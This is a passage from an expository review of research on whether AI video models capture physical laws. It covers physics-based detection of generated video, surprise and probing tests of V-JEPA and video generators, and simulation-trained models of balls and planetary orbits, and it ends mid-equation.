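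*Moiré Video Authentication* (2026) comes closer to a named test. Moiré fringes are the broad bands that appear when two fine patterns overlap, and optics determines how they move. The study measured how well the fringes followed the predicted relation in 86 real and 92 generated videos. The correlation averaged 0.87 for real videos and 0.57 for generated ones, but the two groups overlapped. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a cutoff of 0.75 would misclassify about a fifth of the videos in each. Physics-based computer renderings scored almost perfectly, even though no camera had filmed them.

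### Whether the flaws are disappearing

He, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *MPF-Net* that physical errors are a poor basis for detection because better generators are "smoothing out" these errors. They instead analyze the small pixel changes between consecutive frames. A generator uses the same fixed network to draw every frame, so these changes should have a more regular pattern than the noise from a real camera. At low frame rates and with heavy compression noise, the part of their detector that uses these changes sometimes did little better than guessing.

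They don't measure how often successive generators break physical laws, but results from the MotionPhys detector fit their argument. The detector's AUC was about 0.99 on four generators from around 2023, including Stable Video Diffusion and AnimateDiff, but only 0.60 on Wan 2.1, from 2025.

*VIDEOVERITAS* (Tan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on videos from newer generators such as Sora 2 and Kling 2.5. NSG-VD, which draws on conservation principles, averaged 55 percent accuracy, although it had done well on older benchmarks. It scored only 52 percent on test videos from the same collections that Tan and colleagues had used to train it, so better generators can't fully explain its low average. Their own detector, a vision-language model also trained to track and count objects, averaged 89 percent but scored only 68 percent on Sora 2.

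Newer generators still make physical errors. Trained raters in *Physion-Eval* found at least one in most videos, including those by Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, and *Orbia* shows that models from 2026 fail to keep places consistent for a full minute. But those raters could replay clips in slow motion, and *Orbia* used camera paths chosen to reveal this failure. Someone who wants to deceive viewers can make many five-second clips in which the camera never turns back, and publish only the best one.

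## Surprise tests and internal readings of object permanence

A tester can show a model a video of an impossible event and measure the model's response, instead of checking videos that the model generates. This works even for models such as V-JEPA, which predict embeddings and generate no video to check. It also suits object permanence, because a hidden object can't be tracked on screen.

### From infants to matched clips

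Developmental psychologists devised this method, called violation of expectation, because infants can't answer questions. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman let five-month-olds watch a screen swing back and forth on a hinge, like a drawbridge, until their interest faded. The researchers then placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it touched the box. In the impossible event, the screen swung all the way over, through the space where the box had stood. The infants looked longer at the full swing even though they had just seen it many times, which suggests that they expected the hidden box to still be there.

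In 2018, Ronan Riochet and colleagues adapted the method for AI in a benchmark called IntPhys. Each scene has four clips, two possible and two impossible. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with the same design. In one of its scenes, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick obstacle in it.

| | The ball changes course | The ball rolls straight on |
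|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the path | Possible | Impossible |
| Clear path | Impossible | Possible |

Each motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. A model that simply reacts more strongly whenever a ball changes course will be right when the path is clear and wrong when there is an obstacle, so it will score 50 percent.

A model has no looking time, so testers use its prediction error. V-JEPA processes the first frames of a clip and predicts the embeddings of the frames that follow. It then processes the actual frames, and the tester calculates

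surprise = |predicted embedding − actual embedding|

averaged over all the numbers in the embedding. The tester repeats this along the clip and counts how often the impossible clip in a pair has the larger error. "Surprise" is only a name for this number. Judging a clip without its partner is harder, because the tester then needs a cutoff that works for every scene, and a busy street can be harder to predict than an empty table even when nothing impossible happens.

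### V-JEPA's scores on the old and new tests

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, found that V-JEPA's prediction error was larger for the impossible clip than for the possible one in 98 percent of IntPhys pairs. The figure was 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel. V-JEPA's developers had trained it only to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos, without labels for possible and impossible events. On IntPhys's private test set, V-JEPA matched or beat human crowd workers on every property.

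A version trained on just 128 hours of distinct video scored above 70 percent on every IntPhys property. Garrido and colleagues took this as evidence against the view that a system needs built-in knowledge of objects, which some psychologists believe infants are born with.

V-JEPA did best on properties of single objects, such as whether they persist and keep their shape. On GRASP, it did not significantly outperform networks with random weights on collisions, solidity or color. The researchers suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, and that the model's frame rate is too low to follow them. The scores are also best cases, because the researchers chose the number of opening frames that gave each model its highest score on each property.

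Bordes and colleagues wanted a test that such models hadn't already mastered. They made 1,416 clips in a video-game engine, with realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. The clips cover permanence, constancy of shape and other properties, continuous motion, and solidity.

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
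| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

VideoMAEv2 fills in missing pixels, and Cosmos-Predict1 is an early NVIDIA video generator. Gemini answered questions about the clips instead of making predictions. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4 percent on the held-out set, or 97 of 172 pairs, and guessing would do at least that well about 5 percent of the time. The main-set scores are slightly inflated because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. People also had a harder task because they judged each clip alone.

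Longer gaps in visibility require more memory, which may explain some of the drop. But the models also scored near chance on the fixed-camera clips, which most resemble the older tests, so the more complicated scenes may also lower scores.

A good score on a surprise test can suggest three separate things about a model: it contains information about whether an event is possible, it uses that information to predict what comes next, and its error rises reliably when an event breaks a physical law. Testers need the third to detect violations from the error. A model can contain the information without using it for prediction or showing a reliable rise in error.

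### An error that followed the motion

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tests the error signal with simulated scenes in which a single sphere falls toward a small platform that is either solid or split by a gap. The sphere then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Only two of the four combinations are physically possible: stopping on the solid platform and falling through the gap.

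The researchers rendered 256 versions of these four cases, varying the camera's position and the sphere's size, color and starting position. V-JEPA 2 received the first second of each clip, while the sphere was still in the air, and predicted the remaining three seconds. The two clips in each setting had the same first second, so the model made the same prediction for both.

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping than for falling, whether or not stopping was lawful. Over the gap, the error was 0.0069 higher for the impossible stop than for the lawful fall. On the solid platform, it was 0.0067 higher for the lawful stop than for the impossible fall.

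Hristov and colleagues then used 24 separate versions to choose the best single cutoff and flagged every clip with an error at or above it.

| | Sphere stops | Sphere falls |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Lawful: 100% flagged | Impossible: 54% flagged |
| Gap | Impossible: 99% flagged | Lawful: 38% flagged |

Across the two settings, the cutoff flagged about 69 percent of lawful clips, including every sphere that landed normally, so the error would be a poor way to detect impossible events. The cutoff's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lawful clips it passed and the share of impossible clips it caught, was 53.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Balanced accuracy was 80.7 percent over the gap and 27.1 percent on the solid platform. If the researchers had tested only the gap, they might have concluded that V-JEPA 2 had learned that objects need support.

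The cutoff flagged more impossible falls than possible ones, so the error may partly reflect whether the platform is solid. But the two platforms also look different and cast different shadows, which could produce the same result.

These results, from one model and one family of simulated scenes, show that a high score on one benchmark doesn't make prediction error a general measure of physical surprise. V-JEPA's 98 percent on IntPhys still stands, because the four-clip design cancels out a simple preference for one kind of motion.

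Hristov and colleagues got similar results with simulated videos of collisions, dominoes and objects pushed by water. They replaced short segments with a single repeated frame. In about 84 percent of segments, the network's average error was at least as high on the frozen version as on the original, even though a motionless scene breaks no physical law. Shifting the colors throughout a segment lowered the error. The network processed the whole segment before making its prediction, so the results may not apply to ordinary forecasting.

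Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested V-JEPA 2 on filmed magic tricks, including ones in which a coin vanishes from a closed hand. They compared the model's prediction error over time with the moments that human viewers had rated as surprising. Across three collections of tricks, the error rose and fell with the amount of movement and identified those moments no better than movement alone did.

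### Reading the prediction for a hidden region

A model that responds weakly when a coin vanishes may have no expectation about the coin, or it may have one that the overall error is too crude to reveal. To tell these apart, Xie and Alanwar built a "belief probe", which examines the model's prediction for the exact region where the hidden object should be.

The belief probe uses both of V-JEPA 2's networks, the encoder that produces embeddings and the predictor that fills in missing ones:

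1. The researchers animate a ball moving along a row, then make two versions of what happens next. In one the ball continues, and in the other it vanishes. The versions differ only inside the strip along which the ball would travel.
2. From that moment on, they remove the strip from the encoder's input, so both versions look the same to the model.
3. The predictor fills in the embeddings for the missing strip.
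4. The encoder, given each complete version, produces the embeddings that the strip would have with the ball and without it.
5. If the prediction is closer to the version with the ball, the researchers count the ball as present.

They repeat this in 60 scenes and record the share in which the ball counts as present at each 0.27-second step. For comparison, they remove the same strip from scenes that never contained a ball. They also score a simple baseline that replaces the predictor and copies the last view of the ball. The results below are for the middle of the three model sizes they tested.

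| Scenes in which the ball counts as present | Just hidden | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Moving ball, copy of the last view | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% | 8% |
| No ball in the scene, same strip removed | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 25% |
| Stationary ball, copy of the last view | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

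The predictor loses a moving ball within 0.3 seconds and only partly retains a stationary one. Copying the last view would preserve both for longer. The smallest and largest versions of V-JEPA 2 also lose the moving ball almost immediately.

The model had not lost all trace of the ball, however. Xie and Alanwar also measured how far each prediction leaned toward one version or the other:

e = (distance to "absent" − distance to "present") / distance between the two

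A positive e means the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. For the moving ball, e fell from +0.014 to −0.030 in the first 0.27 seconds, and this small shift changed the count from 92 percent to zero. In scenes that never had a ball, e was −0.094 at the same moment. The prediction for the moving ball therefore still differed from one for an empty scene, but it was closer to the version without the ball than to the version with it.

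The clearest evidence that the predictor fails to use available information comes from a test in which an opaque box closed over a ball and moved away. For the next 3.5 seconds, a probe on the encoder's embeddings correctly identified whether the box contained a ball 91 to 100 percent of the time. But when the box opened half a second after closing, the same kind of probe detected a ball in only 2 percent of the predictor's outputs, and in none after longer delays.

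A new probe trained on the predictor's outputs could almost perfectly separate scenes where a ball had entered the box from scenes where it hadn't. So the information reached the output, but in a different form from the one the encoder uses for a ball in that place.

The result depends on how much of the surrounding picture the model receives. V-JEPA's developers train it with the same blocks hidden in every frame, covering about 90 percent of the picture. In the main experiment, the strip disappeared only once the ball was hidden, and the rest of the picture stayed visible. When Xie and Alanwar hid a block in every frame, as in training, the predictor kept the ball for up to about half a second. When they also hid 90 percent of the surroundings, the middle-sized model kept it for 1.1 seconds, but the other two did no better than before.

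One explanation is that the predictor fills a hole from its surroundings at the same instant and draws on the past only when it has little else. Xie and Alanwar tested this by letting the ball reappear at the end of the clip. Its return affected the prediction only in the adjacent step, where the share counted as present rose from 0 to 15 percent. They treat the explanation as unproven, partly because another predictor, trained on synthetic scenes with the same kind of masks, kept a moving ball for 1.6 seconds. Still, the main experiment resembles ordinary use, in which a camera records everything except the hidden object.

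All these measurements come from simple animations. In footage of real hands, the failure began at an earlier stage of the model. The researchers added a coin to footage of an open palm, and a probe detected it from the encoder's embeddings with 75 to 89 percent accuracy. Once the hand closed, accuracy fell to between 56 and 59 percent, so the encoder had lost most of the information about the coin before the predictor could use it.

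### Better scores without permanence

Xie and Alanwar next tried to teach the predictor that objects stay inside containers. They kept the encoder unchanged and trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on animations in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The ball then counted as present in every test scene, however long the box had been closed, and the model's IntPhys score rose from 84.2 to 93.3 percent. Learning about containers may have improved the score, but the increase alone does not establish this.

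The researchers checked this by training other copies on similar animations without the container lessons.

| Extra training | IntPhys score | Ball in a closed box counts as present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | At most 17% |
| Balls entering boxes | 93.3% | 100% |
| Moving objects, no container lessons | 94.3% | At most 30% |
| Objects that never move | 93.8% | At most 30% |
| Objects that jump to random places in every frame | 88.7% | At most 30% |

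The copy that never learned about containers did at least as well on IntPhys. Training on randomly jumping objects produced almost half the gain, probably because the model became used to simple computer graphics. The benchmark also ranked the copies differently from the belief probe. The copy trained on still objects had a higher IntPhys score than the copy trained on jumping ones, but after a hidden ball had been moving for about a second, the ball counted as present in only 18 percent of scenes for the first copy, compared with 58 percent for the second.

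Training on closed hands improved the model's coin predictions but lowered its IntPhys score. The researchers trained both parts of the model on footage in which a hand closed on a coin, closed after someone had taken the coin away, or closed without ever having held one. On eight new events, the model predicted the coin correctly in all three situations, though only three of those events included a removed coin. Its IntPhys score dropped to about 30 percent, well below chance.

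The container training taught the predictor something cruder than an understanding of boxes. In most scenes, it still filled the hidden interval with a ball for 1.6 seconds when later frames showed that the ball's path was empty. Its perfect score was on the same kind of animation it had trained on, and it scored between 85 and 97 percent when the backgrounds were natural images. The training did not improve its performance on IntPhys 2.

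IntPhys scores can also change a lot with small choices in the test. Xie and Alanwar got their 84.2 percent score by giving the model two opening frames. The same model scored 70 percent under their version of a rule that uses the lowest error across several opening lengths. They couldn't explain why the largest V-JEPA 2 scored only 54.2 percent with two opening frames.

### Probes of video generators

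A diffusion generator doesn't predict the next frames of an existing video, so a tester can't measure its surprise in the same way. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) instead looked for physical information in the internal activity of three generators: Wan, CogVideoX and LTX. They ran generation backward, turning each existing clip into noise over 100 steps, and recorded the activity along the way. They trained probes on 60 percent of the clips to distinguish possible from impossible events and tested them on the rest.

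On average across IntPhys and InfLevel, probes on all three generators beat probes on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. Probes on the smallest generator, a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan, reached 81 percent, compared with 71 percent for V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input scored no better than 50 percent. The generator's main network must therefore have organized the information in a form that a simple probe could read, although nobody had trained it to judge physics.

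For a ball thrown along a curve, the probes also recovered its starting position almost perfectly from all three generators, and its starting speed almost perfectly from CogVideoX and LTX.

Esmati and colleagues conclude that video generators encode more about physics than their videos show. They did not measure errors in the generators' own videos, but the tests in *WorldBench* and *Principia* found large errors in videos by CogVideoX and Wan. The studies used different scenes and sometimes different model versions, so their results are only loosely comparable. The findings also conflict less than the claim suggests, because recognizing that a finished clip is impossible is easier than producing one that obeys physical laws, for both models and people.

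The advantage over V-JEPA 2 largely disappeared on IntPhys 2. All the models scored between about 55 and 68 percent on its four principles. The generators were slightly ahead on solidity, and V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE led on tests of whether objects keep their properties.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) used several kinds of probe to compare training methods. The linear probe received one average of the embeddings from the whole clip, while the "attentive" probe received all of them, so it could compare different places and moments. The comparison used IntPhys 2 and Minimal Video Pairs, a collection of paired clips that are similar but need opposite answers.

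Their scores look lower than those in other studies because the rules are stricter. On IntPhys 2, the probe must rate both possible clips in a scene above both impossible ones. Guessing succeeds about 17 percent of the time, because there are six equally likely choices for the top two of four clips. On the pairs, both answers must be right, which would happen 25 percent of the time with independent guesses.

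| Model | What it learned to predict | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | Pairs, linear | Pairs, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Missing embeddings | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Missing embeddings | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Missing embeddings | 36.6% | 58.8% | 43.2% | 92.5% |
| VideoMAE | Missing pixels | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
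| VideoMAE-v2 | Missing pixels | 51.0% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | Video without added noise | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

No training method is best on every measure. VideoMAE has the best score on IntPhys 2 with an attentive probe and the worst with a linear probe. The IntPhys 2 figures are also imprecise, because the test set has only 51 scenes, so each scene is worth about two percentage points. V-JEPA 2's score varied by about 12 points between training runs of the attentive probe.

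An attentive probe is powerful enough that it might have learned the task itself, with little help from the video model. Punzo and colleagues tested this by training the probe on scrambled labels. Its score on IntPhys 2 fell to between 8 and 20 percent, around the level of guessing, so the real labels matched something in the embeddings.

Shuffling the frames lowered most scores, but on IntPhys 2 it made no difference to V-JEPA 2.1's scores with either the linear or the attentive probe. Those probes relied on information that didn't depend on the order of events, which is hard to reconcile with tracking a hidden object through time.

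### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A model may never use the information that a probe finds in it. The direct test is to change that information inside the model and see whether its behavior changes.

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) trained a linear probe on the sixth of VideoMAE's 12 layers. The probe separated possible from impossible IntPhys clips with 70 percent accuracy. Its weights define a direction in the model's internal activity that points toward "impossible". Adding enough of this direction made the probe classify every clip as impossible, and subtracting it made it classify every clip as possible. Alam concludes that physical reasoning in VideoMAE is "directly steerable".

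This doesn't follow, because the probe that supplied the direction also measured the effect. If w is the list of the probe's weights, b a constant and f the model's average activity at that layer, the probe's score is w·f + b. Adding α units of the probe's direction, w/|w|, changes the score to

w·(f + αw/|w|) + b = w·f + b + α|w|

The score must rise by α|w|, whatever the model does with its activity. The same would be true of a direction that separated clips by brightness. Alam also found that making the change in later layers had no effect, and took this as evidence that the model's physical information sits at or before the sixth layer. But a change in a later layer can't alter activity already computed in an earlier one. A better test would measure VideoMAE's own output, for example by checking whether it fills in a missing patch differently.

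Esmati and colleagues came closer by adding noise to one block of a generator's network at a time while it produced a video. They ran each finished video back through the generator and used their probes to judge its plausibility. In Wan, noise in the early blocks lowered the plausibility reading most, although the probes read physical information best from a block about three-quarters of the way through. The block where information is easiest to read is therefore not necessarily the most important for producing the video. However, noise in an early block passes through all the later ones and may damage the whole picture, which could lower the plausibility reading even if the early blocks have no special role in physics.

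The evidence that some models use information about actions is better. Hristov and colleagues gave three action-conditioned models both the correct action and a reversed one, and compared each prediction with the same real outcome. The reversed action increased the error in all three models, so their predictions depended on the action.

The error still wasn't specific to physics. In a task where the agent pushes a block across a table, changing the colors of a motionless scene raised one model's error 16 times as much as giving it the wrong action. A higher error is reasonable because a sudden color change is unusual, but the error alone doesn't show whether the model predicted movement wrongly or the colors changed.

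### The dispute over generators and latent predictors

Garrido and colleagues argue that predicting embeddings leads to better physical understanding because the model can ignore unpredictable detail. In their tests, V-JEPA far outperformed VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels. Hristov and colleagues found a modest advantage for V-JEPA 2 over VideoMAE on IntPhys 2, where linear probes scored 58 percent with V-JEPA 2 and 49 percent with VideoMAE.

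The case for generators rests partly on Esmati and colleagues' probes and partly on results from Cosmos-Predict1. Cosmos learned to predict compressed video in order to generate it, yet it scored 85.4 percent on the original IntPhys, almost level with V-JEPA 2. Xie and Alanwar found that it also kept track of a ball in a stationary box for more than two seconds. Both models failed when the box moved with the ball inside.

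Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of probe. Esmati and colleagues averaged each model's activity before giving it to a linear probe, and the generators scored higher. When Punzo and colleagues used a linear probe on averaged embeddings from their video pairs, more than half of which come from InfLevel, LTX also scored slightly higher than V-JEPA. With the attentive probe, V-JEPA led by 12 points. Averaging apparently discards much of what V-JEPA represents about particular places and moments, so a comparison based only on linear probes can understate what the model represents. The clips also differed, since Esmati and colleagues gave LTX 97 frames of each video and Punzo and colleagues gave it 16.

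None of these comparisons isolates the training objective, because the models also differ in size, design and training videos. Factors other than the objective matter, since Xie and Alanwar changed what V-JEPA 2 retained about hidden objects by changing the masks and the videos, while it still predicted embeddings. Garrido and colleagues caution that their results don't show that pixel predictors can't learn intuitive physics. To isolate the objective's effect, researchers would need to train the same network on the same videos with each objective, then compare the results with more than one kind of probe.

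## Models trained in simulated worlds with known laws

When a commercial video generator shows a ball falling correctly, it may have learned how things fall, or it may be imitating similar balls in its training videos. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because they don't know what those videos contained. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model from scratch on a simulator's output. They then know the law governing the objects' motion and every case the model has seen, so they can test it on cases that obey the same law but lie outside the training range.

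Suppose every ball in the training videos rolls at a steady speed between 1 and 4. The videos fit both the rule that a ball keeps its speed and the rule that a ball moves like the most similar ball in the training set. The two rules lead to nearly the same prediction for a ball at speed 3 but different predictions for a ball at speed 6.

### Balls in a two-dimensional world

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, simulated a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball falling after being thrown sideways. Their diffusion models received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. Software then compared the speeds in the generated frames with the simulator's.

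Within the training range, the results were almost perfect. In the constant-speed test, the error was 0.022 for the smallest model with 30,000 training videos and 0.012 for a model of 310 million parameters with 3 million videos, compared with 0.010 when measuring the simulator's own videos. When the balls' speeds or sizes were outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 36 times its error within the range. More data didn't reliably reduce this kind of error. A mid-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328 and then rose to 0.358 as the training set grew from 30,000 to 3 million videos.

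The models did much better when a new case fell between training cases. Kang and colleagues trained a model only on speeds from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4. When the opening frames showed a ball at a medium speed, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down until its speed fell within one of the two training ranges, which violates the law of inertia. A model trained with a narrower gap between the ranges got most of the missing speeds right.

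To test whether models copy training examples, the researchers trained one model on videos of fast balls moving only to the right and another on the same videos plus their mirror images. Both models made slow balls move too fast. The second also sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction, as if following a mirrored example. But a slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a fast ball moving right than to one moving left. If the model was copying the most similar example, it must have used some other measure of similarity, which the experiment didn't identify.

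In another test, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. When given opening frames that showed a blue ball, the models immediately turned it into a square, with no exceptions in 1,400 test cases. From similar comparisons, the researchers concluded that the models match new cases to training examples by color first, then size, velocity and shape. But the training videos in this test fit the rule "blue objects are square" as well as they fit "objects keep their shape." Real footage contains blue objects of many shapes, so large video generators may not prioritize these features in the same order.

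Scale helped more with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues used scenes in which four of eight object types, such as bars, jars and balls, fall and collide. When the model had trained on six combinations, people judged 67 percent of its videos of new combinations physically abnormal. When it had trained on 60, the figure fell to 10 percent. The researchers concluded that variety matters more than volume, but their experiment can't separate the two. Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the larger training set also had ten times as many videos.

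### Later tests outside the training range

Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to action-conditioned world models in *ACWM-Phys*. They trained a separate model in each of eight simulated environments, then changed something physical, such as the length of a rope. The table gives the squared pixel error, in thousandths, for only the moving parts of the picture.

| Task | What changed | Error inside the range | Error outside the range | Outside ÷ inside |
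|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push cubes | Number of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Stack cubes | Target position | 10.9 | 13.4 | 1.2 |
| Pour water | Water level | 11.8 | 14.2 | 1.2 |
| Move cloth | Cloth size | 63.7 | 93.7 | 1.5 |
| Move a two-link arm | Goal region | 5.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| Push sand | Amount of sand | 6.2 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| Move a seven-joint arm | Workspace | 13.5 | 53.8 | 4.0 |
| Push rope | Rope length | 2.6 | 12.9 | 4.9 |

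Xue and colleagues conclude that the models generalize well when the geometry is simple, as with the cubes and the two-link arm, and badly with cloth and the seven-joint arm. The absolute increases in error support this, but the cloth error grew by about the same proportion as the two-link arm's, so cloth seems to be hard for the model both inside and outside the range. Performance on rope, the easiest task inside the range, deteriorated most outside it.

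Some of the videos showed a model breaking a physical law, which pixel errors alone don't establish. With unfamiliar amounts of water, part of the liquid sometimes disappeared, and cubes occasionally vanished.

A model can also fail on a familiar law because a prediction requires too many steps. Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026), in *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, trained models on five balls bouncing around a box. Each collision affects later ones, so a longer video contains a longer chain of events. The researchers read the balls' positions and velocities from the generated video, ran the simulator forward five frames from that state, and compared the result with the model's output. This tests the video's consistency without requiring the whole video to match a reference.

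In models that generate the whole clip at once, the error grew with the length of the video. With a single ball it stayed nearly flat, so length alone wasn't the cause. Generating the video in order, a few frames at a time, reduced the error, and so did adding layers to the network. Using more than about 50 denoising steps didn't consistently help. Diaz Chao and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. A network that removed noise perfectly could recover a fully predictable future in one step, so repeating the step adds no new reasoning about the chain of collisions.

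The five-frame check is designed to exclude errors that build up over time, so it restarts from the model's own picture each time. This is consistent with the earlier point that frame-by-frame generation accumulates errors.

Other researchers have tried to improve generalization by building in more physical structure. The simulator in *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) keeps an explicit three-dimensional representation of the scene. It was trained only on single objects hitting the ground, but in the examples shown it also handled collisions between several objects and scenes with the ground removed. Without the ground, a fine-tuned version of Cosmos often left objects hanging in the air. *Learning How the World Evolves* presents its system as the first video world model to extrapolate learned dynamics beyond its training distribution.

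### A model that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler could accurately predict where a planet would be without knowing the law of gravity, because he knew that its orbit was an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse by a force that also accounts for the motion of other objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network trained on orbits would learn Newton's law.

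They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a star and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

The inductive bias probe tests what such a model assumes when it has little information. Despite its name, it doesn't read the model's internal activity. It trains copies of the model on small new tasks and compares how they fill in the missing answers:

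1. The tester picks a candidate world model and works out the true state for each input. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities.
2. The tester invents a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of its components, and calculates it for 100 examples.
3. A copy of the model trains on those 100 examples, then predicts the quantity for inputs it hasn't seen.
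4. The tester repeats this with 100 invented quantities, starting from a fresh copy each time.
5. For each pair of unseen inputs, the tester measures how similar the copies' predictions are.
6. An "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state, goes through the same procedure for comparison.

If m_D(x) is the prediction for input x by the copy trained on dataset D, the similarity of two inputs in the orbit study is

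I(x, x′) = −average over D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²

A value near zero means the copies nearly always give the same answer for both inputs. If the model extrapolates from the true state, its similarities should match the oracle's.

A simpler experiment with a walker on a line of five positions shows why this works. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2. The researchers randomly labeled each position 0 or 1 and trained a copy of the transformer on a few labeled walks. A model that tracks position should give both walks the same label, whatever the labels are. The transformer's top predicted next move was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for treating walks to the same position alike, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

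The orbit model did badly too. Its copies often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in nearly the same state.

However, a model with higher probe scores is not always better at learning related tasks. On the board game Othello, an untrained transformer scored 0.71 for treating identical boards alike and 0.84 for telling different boards apart, while the trained one scored 0.70 and 0.62. But the trained model was much better at learning new tasks about the board. It identified which player had more pieces with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for the untrained model. Vafa and colleagues report that probe scores correlate with performance on such tasks, but these two models are an exception.

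In Othello, a model trained to reconstruct the board often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. This suggests that the models keep what they need to predict the next move and lose some other information about the board.

### The force law that wasn't there

Vafa and colleagues then trained the orbit model to predict gravitational force, which follows Newton's law:

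F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The model could infer almost nothing about a planet's mass from its orbit, because light and heavy planets follow nearly the same path around a much heavier star. To make the test fair, the researchers included two true force values from each test system in the training data. The masses don't change along an orbit, so the model only had to work out how the force depends on distance. If the distance doubles, the force should fall to a quarter.

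The predictions were poor. The researchers ran symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the predictions and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it used predictions from an oracle that knew the true state. Training on pairs of bodies with more similar masses didn't help the transformer.

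The model hadn't applied Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues say it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which they call a galaxy. But the five galaxies were random draws from one set of predictions by one model, so it's more likely that no short formula fitted the predictions and the search for a formula picked up chance patterns in each draw.

The researchers also gave three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, the positions in an orbit and ten force values, without saying the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. This task tests whether a model recognizes that gravity is relevant, not whether it knows Newton's law.

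### The reply: ellipses and forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to choices in the model's design. The first was how it represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, a symbol that the network represents by a list of numbers. These lists start out random, so neighboring bins are initially no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

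Liu and colleagues checked how well it had done so by fitting a straight-line relation between the tokens' numbers and their true positions in the published model. The fit had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. In smaller experiments with simulated waves, the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

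Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning gravity because the force depends on distance, but that may be too strong. They acknowledge that the network could store the map in a form that a linear fit misses. A model that predicts orbits so accurately must contain good information about position somewhere.

They instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up from step to step until planets fell into the sun or flew away, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with imperfect input. They tested each model by giving it 50 points of an orbit and measuring how far its predictions for the next 50 were from the true path, on average. Once they had tuned the noise level and the number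 of bins, ordinary numbers gave more accurate predictions than bins for every size of training set.

With a context window of 100 past positions, the network apparently learned Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse and continuing along it, but still not Newton's method of computing motion from force. Linear probes could recover the ellipse's dimensions and orientation from the network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force.

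Newton's method needs only the last two positions. With a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − (Δt)² GM rₜ/|rₜ|³

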